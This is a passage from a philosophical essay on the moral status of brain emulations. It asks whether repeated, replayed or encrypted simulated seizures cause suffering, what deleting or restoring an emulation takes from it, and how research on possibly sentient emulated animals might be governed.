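The wrong most plausibly stops between simulating the torture and loading the saved steps. A functionalist can treat the saved steps as only a record of John's pain, like the recorded voltages in Gidon and colleagues' replay experiment. Several replies to the post express roughly this view. On this view, the torture happened when the computer first calculated it, so running the simulation to obtain the recording was terrible, but loading the recording again adds little or nothing to the wrong.

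There is no sharp line between a simulation and a recording. Another reader imagines a computer that looks up some of its results in a table instead of calculating them. Looking up the whole ten seconds at once would be much like playing a recording, while looking up only each neuron's response and calculating the rest would be much like running an ordinary simulation. A table could also cover groups of neurons or whole brain regions, and there is no obvious size at which John would stop feeling anything.

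If loading the saved steps is harmless, encrypting them makes no moral difference. The moral question is harder if someone encrypts the simulation itself, a case Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone could run John's torture this way and hide the only key in another galaxy, and to everyone here the computer would seem to be processing gibberish.

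The essay *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that if a digital mind can be conscious, it should stay conscious when encrypted while the key is nearby, because the encryption is then just another layer of software. Moving the key to another galaxy doesn't change what the computer does, so it is hard to see how that could end any pain the mind feels. If the pain continues, someone could give an emulation seizures that nobody without the key could detect or stop.

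### One seizure run 1,000 times

Suppose a modeller saves the woman's state just before her seizure and runs it 1,000 times with the same inputs. Each run contains the same minute of terror. She suffers for 16 hours and 40 minutes if every run counts, but for only one minute if identical runs count once.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends the view that every run counts, which he calls Duplication. The opposite view, Unification, is that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. He gives several arguments against Unification:

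- Torturing someone is no less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain happens to be in the same state somewhere else.
- The universe may well be infinite. If it is, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, so on Unification nobody could ever add any pain to the world.
- Scientists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. We can trust our own result because such observers are rare, but if identical experiences count once, the mistaken experiences are about as numerous as the accurate ones.

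The case for Unification starts from functionalism. Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it is unclear why it should matter how many times the processing physically happens. It is also hard to say what counts as a single run. For example, you could treat each wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, and so count the computer as two computers running the same program.

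Bostrom had already considered wires like these. He thinks that imagining a line down the middle of every wire changes nothing, but that putting insulation along the line creates a second mind, because each half could then respond to different inputs without the other, even if they always receive the same ones. This is a reasonable way to count, but it strangely implies that there may be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78, if the insulation leaks or the computer's parts behave partly at random. Bostrom accepts this and argues that fractions would also arise with a single unreliable computer, so they aren't a special problem for Duplication.

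His test helps with a case that Aaronson raises, in which a computer runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. If the computer performs each operation three times and votes before starting the next, the three processes are never independent for long enough to support separate experiences. If it completes all three runs and votes only at the end, there are three seizures. The modeller's 1,000 runs would then contain 3,000 seizures and 50 hours of terror, and the modeller might not know that the computer was set to work this way.

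The total could also be much smaller if the program recognised that the runs were identical, calculated one of them, and loaded the saved results for the other 999. If loading saved results is harmless, the woman would suffer for one minute even on Bostrom's view. Working out how much suffering a project causes therefore requires knowing both how many runs it reports and how its software works.

Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. Their view and Bostrom's earlier arguments seem right to me about pain, but people have different intuitions about repeated happiness.

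Kent imagines that Alice is dying at 21, but doctors can still scan her brain. They could emulate the rest of her life many times, or emulate many different dying people once each. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be worth less than a billion different people. He calls this view replication inferiority. A stronger view, replication futility, is that repeating Alice's life adds no value. He suspects Parfit leaned towards this stronger view, because Parfit thought having two successors would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the years lived.

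These intuitions don't transfer well to seizures. A billion copies of one happy life may seem wasteful because variety is valuable, but how bad a seizure is doesn't depend on whether it is new. Kent also suggests that it may be unfair to give Alice many lives and other people none. With seizures, unfairness makes the repeats worse, because one woman has to go through all 1,000. Someone could therefore think that repeating a happy life adds little value and still count every repeated seizure in full.

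### Small differences between runs

Now suppose the model includes random noise, so that in each run a different spot in the woman's visual field flickers for an instant. Bostrom's total stays the same. But if exactly identical experiences count only once, the total jumps from one minute to 16 hours and 40 minutes, because the 1,000 seizures are now all different. A flicker she barely notices can't plausibly make that much difference.

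Kent argues that nearly identical lives must together have nearly the same value as identical ones, which avoids a sudden jump in value when lives differ slightly. Anyone who counts identical runs once then has to discount similar runs too, and decide how similar they must be. Kent doesn't have a formula for this. He asks whether two sheep or two worker ants differ enough to count separately, and warns that people could use such a formula to dehumanise groups they dislike. It would be very strange to say that 1,000 sheep having almost the same painful seizure in almost the same field was hardly worse than one sheep having it, and this is a good reason to count every run.

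Noise can also have large effects. Suppose that in 300 of the runs it makes the seizure spread after 20 seconds, and the woman loses awareness. The total is then 700 × 60 + 300 × 20 = 48,000 seconds of terror, or 13 hours and 20 minutes. The modeller couldn't calculate this total by multiplying the duration of terror in one run by 1,000.

### What deletion takes away

If the modeller deletes the woman painlessly, she won't suffer, but she will lose the rest of her life. According to the deprivation account of death, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in 1970, death is bad for the person who dies because of this loss, and it is worse the more good life it takes away.

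In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that it also matters how closely someone is connected now to the person who would have lived that life. A newborn has more years ahead than a 30-year-old but can't look forward to them or plan for them, so McMahan thinks the newborn has a weaker "time-relative interest" in continuing to live. Roughly, the strength of this interest is the value of the future life multiplied by the strength of the connection to it.

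Suppose the woman has 40 good years ahead, and her connection to them has an average strength of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her interest in living them is then 40 × 0.8 = 32. If someone restarts an old copy of her instead, she may also have an interest in the life the copy goes on to live. That interest will be weaker if the copy is older, because an older copy lacks more of her memories and plans. The numbers below are invented and apply to a copy that also has 40 good years ahead.

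| What remains when her run ends | Her connection to its future | Interest that remains | Interest lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 32 |
| A copy from childhood, which someone restarts | 0.05 | 2 | 30 |
| A ten-year-old copy, which someone restarts | 0.4 | 16 | 16 |
| Yesterday's copy, which someone restarts | 0.79 | 31.6 | 0.4 |
| An identical twin, already running | 0.8 | 32 | 0 |

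The deprivation account has trouble with old copies, such as one that restores a woman to the age of five. If the woman and the restored child are the same person, she has lost no future years, so the restoration seems to do her little harm. If they are different people, she has lost everything. McMahan's approach implies, more believably, that she has lost most of what mattered to her.

The table assumes that a copy can preserve what matters in survival, which McMahan would probably reject. He holds that people's rational concern for their own future depends on their brains continuing to exist. If the physical computer takes the place of the brain, the woman may have no such concern for a copy that runs on another machine, and she could lose the full 32 if her own run were lost, even with a perfect backup.

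Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths", which seem less bad than ordinary deaths. An emulation might die taking a risk and come back from a backup without its memories since the last save. Restoring the woman after her seizure has the same result, since her noon self ends and her nine o'clock self continues.

Schwitzgebel develops the idea in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), which describes a conscious AI person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months before. She has to retake her knitting course, and she dreads giving the lectures in China that she learns the earlier Shriya promised to give. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps keep the promise, but perhaps not if the backup had been five years old. He suggests that death may be a matter of degree for beings like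 her.

A backup protects someone only if somebody will run it. If a company deletes the emulated woman and leaves yesterday's copy in an archive that nobody will open, she loses the same 40 years as she would without the copy. Deleting the backup of someone who is still running can also be wrong, even if she never needs it, because it puts her at risk of permanent death.

Deleting a running twin is the most puzzling case. If the two women are in identical states and receive identical inputs, everything that the deleted one remembers, loves and plans will continue in the other, so it is hard to say what she has lost. But if Bostrom is right, deleting her reduces the good experience to come from 80 years to 40. Someone who thinks that 1,000 identical seizures are worse than one can't consistently say that deleting a happy twin removes nothing of value, unless repeated happiness counts for less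 than repeated pain.

The twins would stop being identical as soon as the modeller told one of them that she would be deleted. Only she would then be afraid. Her twin's survival might comfort her, but her fear would be no less real.

### Whether being copyable changes anything

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse if what is lost is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. He therefore thinks that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, but that deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property. He suspects that human brains might be impossible to copy exactly, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. If so, every human death destroys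 something irreplaceable.

On Aaronson's account, deleting the last copy of an emulation is wrong because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. This explains well why the last copy matters, but less well why murder wrongs the victim. Killing a hermit who never speaks to anyone still takes his life away from him, even though he contributes little to society's knowledge.

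Copies also diverge. If the woman has been running for a year since her last backup, deleting her destroys a year of thoughts and experiences that exist nowhere else. By Aaronson's own principle, this should be much worse than property damage, though less bad than deleting every copy.

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson asks how deleting an AI could be murder or not depending on whether a printout of its code sits in a closet on the other side of the world. Human deaths can also depend on distant facts, such as whether a faraway hospital has the antidote to a poison. The printout matters if someone will find it and use it to restart the AI. But whoever deleted the AI without knowing about the printout still acted like a murderer.

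Whether someone has a backup could reasonably affect whom to rescue. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or two AI people with seven-month-old backups, and thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans. But he points out that if irreplaceable people always come first, AI people will never have fully equal rights.

### An emulation that cannot stop seizing

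Suppose an early human emulation has seizures almost continuously, and every attempt to retune it fails. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Researchers might not be allowed to switch them off.

BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the argument from Sandberg's 2014 paper that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human, it would be wrong to pull the plug on an emulation in the same condition. Researchers could then be left with many emulated "patients" that need significant resources, do nothing to improve the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

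Withdrawing life support from a human patient is permanent, whereas a modeller can save an emulation's exact state and stop the run. A rule against killing patients doesn't obviously forbid pausing emulations. If pausing is permissible, researchers don't have to choose between running a faulty emulation for ever and deleting it.

Storage is also fairly cheap. The forum post about John Smith estimates that a human brain has about 120 trillion synapses, so at one byte per synapse, storing a single moment would take 120 terabytes. A complete record of a 60-second seizure, at a thousand steps per second, would take 60,000 times as much, but restarting the emulation doesn't require one. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the full state whenever a run ends, so that people could later revive the systems and give them better lives. They think it might be reasonable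 to spend about 0.1% of the budget on this.

Whether to keep the emulation running, store it or delete it depends on what its life is like:

- If it is terrified during its seizures and has little relief between them, keeping it running is the worst option. Storing it stops the suffering as quickly as deleting it would, and leaves open the chance of a cure.
- If it never has a conscious moment, running it does it neither good nor harm. Storing it costs less and loses nothing.
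- If it has bad seizures but enjoys much of its life in between, it should normally keep running. Storing it to save money would be like putting a patient into a coma to save on nursing.

The usual case for euthanasia is that a patient is suffering unbearably, has no hope of recovery and wants to die. Storing an emulation relieves its suffering, and recovery might become possible while the file exists, so the main reason left to delete it is the patient's wishes. Some people would hate the thought of strangers waking them in 200 years, when everyone they knew was dead. If the emulation can say clearly between seizures that it wants to be deleted, the modeller should take this as seriously as a human patient's refusal of treatment.

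An emulation might instead ask the modeller to restore a copy from before its illness. Schwitzgebel describes a similar case in which the restored Shriya becomes severely depressed and ends her life in the hope that an earlier version of her will do better. He asks whether this is suicide. It seems closer to a drastic treatment that makes her lose some memories if the earlier copy is recent, but if the copy is 20 years old, she is giving up most of her life so that someone much younger can try again.

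An emulation that has had seizures since its first moment has no healthy earlier state to restore. Researchers could correct the fault in the original scan and start a new run, but this might not cure the faulty emulation. If the faulty emulation has no memories or plans, it has almost no connection to the healthy mind that would replace it. On McMahan's view, it would also lose very little by being deleted. If its connection to 40 good years were 0.02, its interest in living them would be 0.8, compared with the woman's 32. The deprivation account could treat the two deletions as equally bad if researchers could have cured the faulty emulation.

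We don't know which account is right, and storing the faulty emulation avoids having to choose between them. But a file saved in the middle of a seizure will continue that seizure as soon as someone runs it, so researchers should also save the last calm state, if there was one, and label both clearly. Someone could also steal the file and run it 1,000 times. If researchers can't keep it safe, and the emulation would almost certainly suffer whenever anyone ran it, deleting it could be the kindest thing to do.

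Storage could also become a way of deleting people without admitting it. A laboratory might promise to revive its patients when treatments improve, then never check for better ones. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. An emulation that would wake up terrified would benefit more from a right to regular review. Someone outside the laboratory could check every few years whether a new treatment was likely to work, and the laboratory would have to pay for trying it.

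## Inducing seizures for research when nobody can tell whether they are felt

Suppose a laboratory has an emulation of a rat's brain and wants to give it seizures to test a new treatment. The researchers have to decide what they may do to it without knowing whether it can feel anything. They can't find out by watching it, because an accurate emulation would squeal and run away whether or not it was in pain.

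### Treating the copy like the animal

In a 2014 paper quoted by Ars Technica, Sandberg proposes that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Under this rule, if researchers need a good reason to give a living rat a seizure, they need an equally good reason to give one to the emulated rat. According to BioEdge, the rule requires only the assumption that an emulation could have the original's mental properties. Someone who doubts that software feels anything can still follow it.

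Sandberg told Live Science that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". Researchers lose some time and data if they are gentle with an emulation that feels nothing, but if they treat an emulation as equipment and it can feel, they could terrify it thousands of times.

Doctors have made the second kind of mistake with people. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of her brain and spinal cord. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain what they were doing to her. She later reported that having her airway suctioned had been painful and frightening. Her case is a good reason not to treat a lack of response as proof that nobody is suffering. It is weaker support for caution about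 software, because no program has a known history of being conscious, as she did before her illness.

Sandberg gives electrical activity unlike the real animal's as an example of evidence that an emulation isn't sentient. Such a mismatch would show that the copy was inaccurate, but it couldn't show that an accurate copy felt nothing. An accurate emulation would therefore keep the same protection as the animal until someone had a convincing theory of consciousness. Sandberg suggests that we may eventually need to build a human emulation and ask whether it is in pain, but its answer wouldn't settle the question any more than an emulated rat's squeals would.

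Treating a model like the system it corresponds to is an awkward rule for incomplete models. A virtual epilepsy patient corresponds to a human being, whom nobody may put through a thousand seizures out of curiosity. But the model is so simple that the evidence against its sentience is overwhelming. The simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku is a harder case. It lacks most of what a mouse has, so treating it exactly like a mouse seems wrong, but so does treating it like a spreadsheet.

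Sandberg's rule also permits more than it may seem to. Modebadze, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *A Low Mortality, High Morbidity Reduced Intensity Status Epilepticus (RISE) Model*, note that many experiments start by inducing a period of intense seizures in animals, which can kill many of them or damage large areas of their brains. The magazine Undark reports that both American and European policies allow severe, unrelieved pain when researchers can't get valuable data otherwise. A laboratory that followed the rule could do the same to an emulated rat if it had the same justification. An emulated fly would get very little protection, because laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to real flies.

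### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg also proposes giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or building them without pain systems. He thinks virtual painkillers could work much better than real ones, because a modeller could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

This would help less with seizures than with most experiments, because seizures cause fear more often than pain. A modeller could leave out the amygdala as well, but a seizure in the temporal lobe might then spread differently, and the results might not apply to a real brain. Researchers who use living animals have a similar problem. Undark gives the example of testing a drug for the agony of bone cancer against a placebo, which is hard to do without inflicting pain.

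The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) takes a more general approach in *Artificial Suffering*. He sets out four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer. If he is right, blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. The system must be conscious, for example, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Nobody knows which parts of an emulated rat to remove to get rid of its self-model. Blocking consciousness may be easier, since doctors already induce seizures under general anaesthesia in electroconvulsive therapy. If the emulation was detailed enough to respond to a simulated anaesthetic as a rat would, researchers could anaesthetise it before inducing a seizure. Many anaesthetics also suppress seizures, though, so this would not suit every experiment.

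The emulated rat's life between seizures matters too. Sandberg said at a 2013 conference that emulations should have a good quality of life and that their virtual surroundings might be too boring, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* The living rats in *Semiology, clustering, periodicity and natural history of seizures*, a study of epilepsy in the visual cortex, had enriched cages, though they lived in groups only before surgery. An emulated rat left running in an empty virtual box would be worse off than those rats.

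### Stopping altogether or carrying on as usual

Metzinger would not allow the laboratory to build the emulated rat. He calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. We have no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything but animals, so we can't calculate the risk. He wants researchers to study what suffering is during the ban, which governments could lift early or extend depending on the findings. He admits that this research might itself create the first artificial suffering.

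Birch objects to the word "knowingly" in Metzinger's wording because people can be reckless without knowing it, as a drunk driver is when he believes he is driving safely. Researchers who were convinced that software can't feel could go on giving the emulated rat seizures, while more open-minded colleagues would have to stop. Dropping the word would create a different problem, because nobody can say which research runs the risk.

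The opposite policy is to treat every brain model as ordinary software until someone proves that it feels. This is reasonable for the models that hospitals and laboratories now use to study epilepsy. But models improve gradually, and a laboratory may not notice when its usual practice stops being harmless. Birch fears that people will keep treating such systems as tools and playthings long after they become sentient. He compares the problem to industrial chicken farming, which would have been much easier for governments to prevent in the 1950s than to end now.

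### Proportionate precautions

Birch proposes taking precautions without waiting for agreement about consciousness. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify the risks to its welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short of this standard may be an "investigation priority", which deserves more research but not yet protection.

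He thinks a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse would be a sentience candidate if it showed the same behavior that makes the real animal a candidate. The emulated rat would qualify on the same grounds. An emulation of the worm *C. elegans* would be only an investigation priority, like the worm itself.

Birch would take an emulation's behaviour at face value. He is more suspicious of language models because they learn from human writing what people find convincing about feelings. But an emulation's behaviour has to come from its brain model. The controllers that move the Eon fly's legs learned by imitating real flies, so its lifelike walking is poor evidence that its brain model is a candidate. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku produces no behaviour. For brain tissue grown in a laboratory, Birch proposes that a functioning brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles, or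 an artificial equivalent, would be enough to make it a candidate, but the simulated cortex has neither.

Once a system is a candidate, he thinks it is negligent not to consider precautions, but they should be proportionate to the risk. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to ask four questions about each proposal:

- Is it permissible in principle?
- Would it reduce the risk to an adequate level?
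- Is it reasonably necessary, or would something less costly do?
- Is it consistent with how we treat similar risks?

A ban on all simulated seizures would probably fail the third test, since most models that produce them pose no realistic risk. Letting researchers do whatever they like to the emulated rat would probably fail the fourth test, because they must justify what they do to living rats.

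Birch suggests requiring a licence for any work that creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. Developers would have to explain to an independent panel why the benefits might justify the risks. They would also have to publicly report any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, and disclose how many candidates they were creating. In seizure research, the number of runs could matter as much as the number of candidates.

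### Multiplying harm by its probability

Another approach is to take the amount of suffering an experiment would cause if its subject can feel, and multiply it by the probability that it can.

A laboratory could test a treatment on 20 living rats, each of which has ten seizures with 30 seconds of fear per seizure. If there is a 90% chance that rats can feel this fear, the expected amount of felt fear is 20 × 10 × 30 × 0.9 = 5,400 seconds.

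Another option is to use the emulated rat, assumed to have only a one in 1,000 chance of being able to feel. If each seizure would cause 30 seconds of fear in a rat that can feel, a thousand runs with one seizure each would produce 1,000 × 30 × 0.001 = 30 seconds of expected fear. But modellers often want to try many combinations of settings. Ten parameters with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

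| Experiment | Seizures | Chance that the subject can feel | Expected fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 living rats | 200 | 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Emulated rat, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 30 seconds |
| Emulated rat, every combination | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 8 hours 44 minutes |

The emulation becomes the worse choice at 180,000 runs. A laboratory could pass that number without anyone thinking about it, since the runs need only computer time, whereas 180,000 seizures in living rats would need thousands of animals. Each run has different settings, so this conclusion doesn't depend on whether identical experiences count more than once.

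The result depends heavily on the probability that the emulation can feel, which nobody knows how to measure. If that probability is one in a million, trying every combination produces about 31 seconds of expected fear. If it is 50%, which a functionalist might think is too low, trying them all produces about 182 days. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing that the number of runs matters than for deciding what the laboratory should do.

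Averages also hide how different the possible outcomes are. A million runs do the emulation no harm if it can't feel, but contain 364 days of terror if it can. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, which can favour different policies. A person who most wants to avoid the worst outcome would refuse the million runs. Someone else might go ahead because they are averse to giving up useful research for a precaution that will almost certainly protect nobody.

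Multiplying the chance of feeling by the number of runs can also lead to absurd results. Even if the chance that an Epileptor feels anything is one in a trillion, enough runs would make it look like an emergency. Birch avoids this by requiring a realistic possibility of feeling before any precautions apply. But a model just below that threshold gets no protection, however many times someone runs it. A sensible compromise would be to use the threshold to decide whether a model needs precautions, and the number of runs to help decide how strict they should be.

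### What caution costs

Some of this caution would harm people with epilepsy. According to *Toward the use of novel alternative methods in epilepsy modeling*, a high percentage of patients still can't control their seizures, partly because researchers lack accurate models of how epilepsy develops. Restricting surgeons' use of virtual patients to plan operations would put real patients at risk to protect models that almost certainly feel nothing.

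The harm from restricting detailed emulations is harder to estimate, because nobody knows whether they would lead to better treatments. If they would, a ban until 2050 could seriously harm patients. Someone who is 20 now and has seizures that no drug controls would be 44 when the ban ended.

Forbidding the laboratory to use the emulated rat could also harm animals, because it may well use living ones instead. In the example, replacing the 20 rats with 1,000 runs of the emulation cuts the expected fear from 90 minutes to 30 seconds, so a rule that prevented this would probably increase suffering. But Sandberg has pointed out that scientists will probably have to experiment on real animals to make the virtual ones accurate. An emulated rat would spare animals only if it later replaced more animal experiments than it took to build.

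Zebrafish are another alternative to rats, besides emulations. *Toward the use of novel alternative methods in epilepsy modeling* describes successful work on the drug clemizole using zebrafish with a form of epilepsy. Using zebrafish may not avoid suffering either, since Birch counts all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates.

### Fewer, shorter and milder seizures

Researchers can lower the risk without agreeing on how large it is. Animal research already has principles for this, called the three Rs: replacement (using something other than animals), reduction (using fewer animals) and refinement (hurting them less). *Aligning with the 3Rs* traces them to a book by Russell and Burch, *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, and reports that many countries now include them in their laws.

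For simulated seizures, replacement would mean using the coarsest model that can answer the question. A model with one Epileptor per brain region may be enough to find out which connections a surgeon should cut. Researchers studying a drug's effect on one type of cell could simulate one region in detail and keep the rest of the brain coarse, as the Arbor-TVB software allows. Linssen and Koene propose using functional tests to help decide how much detail an emulation needs, and a seizure modeller could use such tests to decide when to stop adding detail. Simplifying the brain's arousal centres would be risky, though, because the model might then stay conscious throughout a seizure.

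Reduction would mean fewer runs. The rat study of epilepsy in the visual cortex introduced a way to predict how many seizures each rat would have, which lets researchers form treatment groups with similar expected numbers and so use fewer rats. Modellers can do better by running the same saved state with and without the treatment, so that nothing else differs between the runs. They can also search the million combinations with a coarse model and test only the few hundred most promising on the emulation. Sharing recordings would save other laboratories from repeating the seizures. Any count of runs should include those in which the emulation had seizures by accident while its builders were tuning it.

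Refinement would mean making each seizure shorter or less unpleasant. Modebadze and colleagues did this for living rats by developing a less intense way to induce epilepsy that kills few of them. In an emulation, researchers could start the seizure in the visual cortex instead of near the amygdala if their question allowed it, since flashing lights are probably easier to bear than terror. They should also decide in advance when to stop. If they want to know only whether a seizure begins, they can end the run a few seconds after it does. They should do this by pausing the run, since lowering the excitability might not stop the seizure at once. They should then restore a state from before the seizure to prevent any aftereffects. They could also plan to stop if the emulated rat shows unexpected signs of distress, such as trying to escape.

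If the laboratory did 500 runs instead of 1,048,576 and stopped each one after five seconds of fear, the expected total of felt fear would fall from 8 hours 44 minutes to 2.5 seconds. This reduction of more than 12,000-fold would be the same whether the chance that the emulation can feel were one in a million or one in two.

### What laws and ethics committees cover

Current animal research laws were not written with emulations in mind. The 2010 European directive, which *Rationale, Relevance, and Limits of Stress-Induced Psychopathology in Rodents* cites for the three Rs, concerns "the protection of animals used for scientific purposes". The 1986 British law that governed the study of epilepsy in the visual cortex regulates procedures on living animals. A program that copies a rat is not a living animal, so neither law appears to protect it.

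An ethics committee may review a study of virtual epilepsy patients because it uses real patients' scans, but its job is to protect the real patients, not the simulated ones. In 2013 the philosopher John Basl wrote that research on artificial consciousness had no oversight designed to protect its subjects. Metzinger similarly complained in 2021 that no ethics committee or legal procedure systematically represented the interests of future conscious machines.

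Extending existing law to emulations might achieve little. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes laboratory rats and mice, so a law that gave emulations the same protection as the animals they copy would not protect emulated rats. Birch raises this problem for the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI systems the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Sandberg's rule has the same weakness if "treated as the corresponding animal" means treated as the law now treats that animal. It would be better to ask how researchers ought to treat the animal.

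The Human Brain Project might have been expected to produce rules for simulations, and according to *Beyond Research Ethics*, it spent about 3% of its budget on ethics and society. The questions this work faced ranged from protecting human research subjects to whether a brain simulation could become a person, which *Beyond Research Ethics* places at the speculative end. Other work connected with the project covered different questions. In *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience*, Christen, Biller-Andorno and colleagues discuss how to justify such large projects and how computing changes the way scientists work together. Kathinka Evers and two colleagues asked in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* whether simulations could emulate consciousness, and how they might help doctors assess patients in comas and similar states.

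The project reasonably gave priority to people who certainly existed. But asking whether a simulation could become a person is too strict a test for seizure research, since a rat can be terrified without being a person in the usual sense.

Some supporters of emulation want rules before anyone emulates a brain larger than an insect's. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) suggests that an accurate insect emulation may well have some form of consciousness, and presents it as an early chance to develop guidelines. It warns that people could easily dismiss a human emulation as not human and then make it suffer in experiments.

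### Who should enforce the rules

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that the obvious safeguard, having a public authority license and inspect laboratories, puts too much trust in the authority. He imagines a genie offering a deal to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also give Balthasar a device that can alter the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, and should refuse if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether he may accept depends on what stops him from abusing his power.

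Scientists who create emulations would have similar power over them. But inspectors and regulators may also be ignorant or put their own interests first. Chomanski cites several studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and researchers who complain that there is no workable way to measure how well research ethics boards protect people. This is a reason to doubt that a new board would work, though it doesn't show that emulations would be safer without one.

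He suggests making protectors compete. Human-like emulations could earn money and pay a company to protect them, and switch to another if it did a bad job. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. An emulated woman in an epilepsy laboratory would then not depend on the conscience of a single modeller or inspector.

Chomanski concedes that this probably wouldn't work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. For them, he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. The threat of lawsuits would discourage laboratories from abusing the animals, and a share of the damages would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse. Because outsiders would also profit when abuse occurred, he suggests that laboratories' liability insurers might help to keep this incentive in check. Insurers might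 question the need for a million seizures sooner than an ethics board would.

Competition works only if an emulation can leave or someone can prove that it has suffered. A laboratory that owns the computer can stop the emulated woman from contacting a protection company, or restore her to a state from before she asked for one. Someone with legal power over the laboratory would have to guarantee her right to leave. Anyone who sued on behalf of the emulated rat would have to convince a court that its seizures hurt it, which nobody can show. The law could solve this by adopting Sandberg's rule and requiring the laboratory to produce evidence that the rat does not feel. Competing companies could then help to find abuses, but they would still need shared laws and courts able to enforce them.
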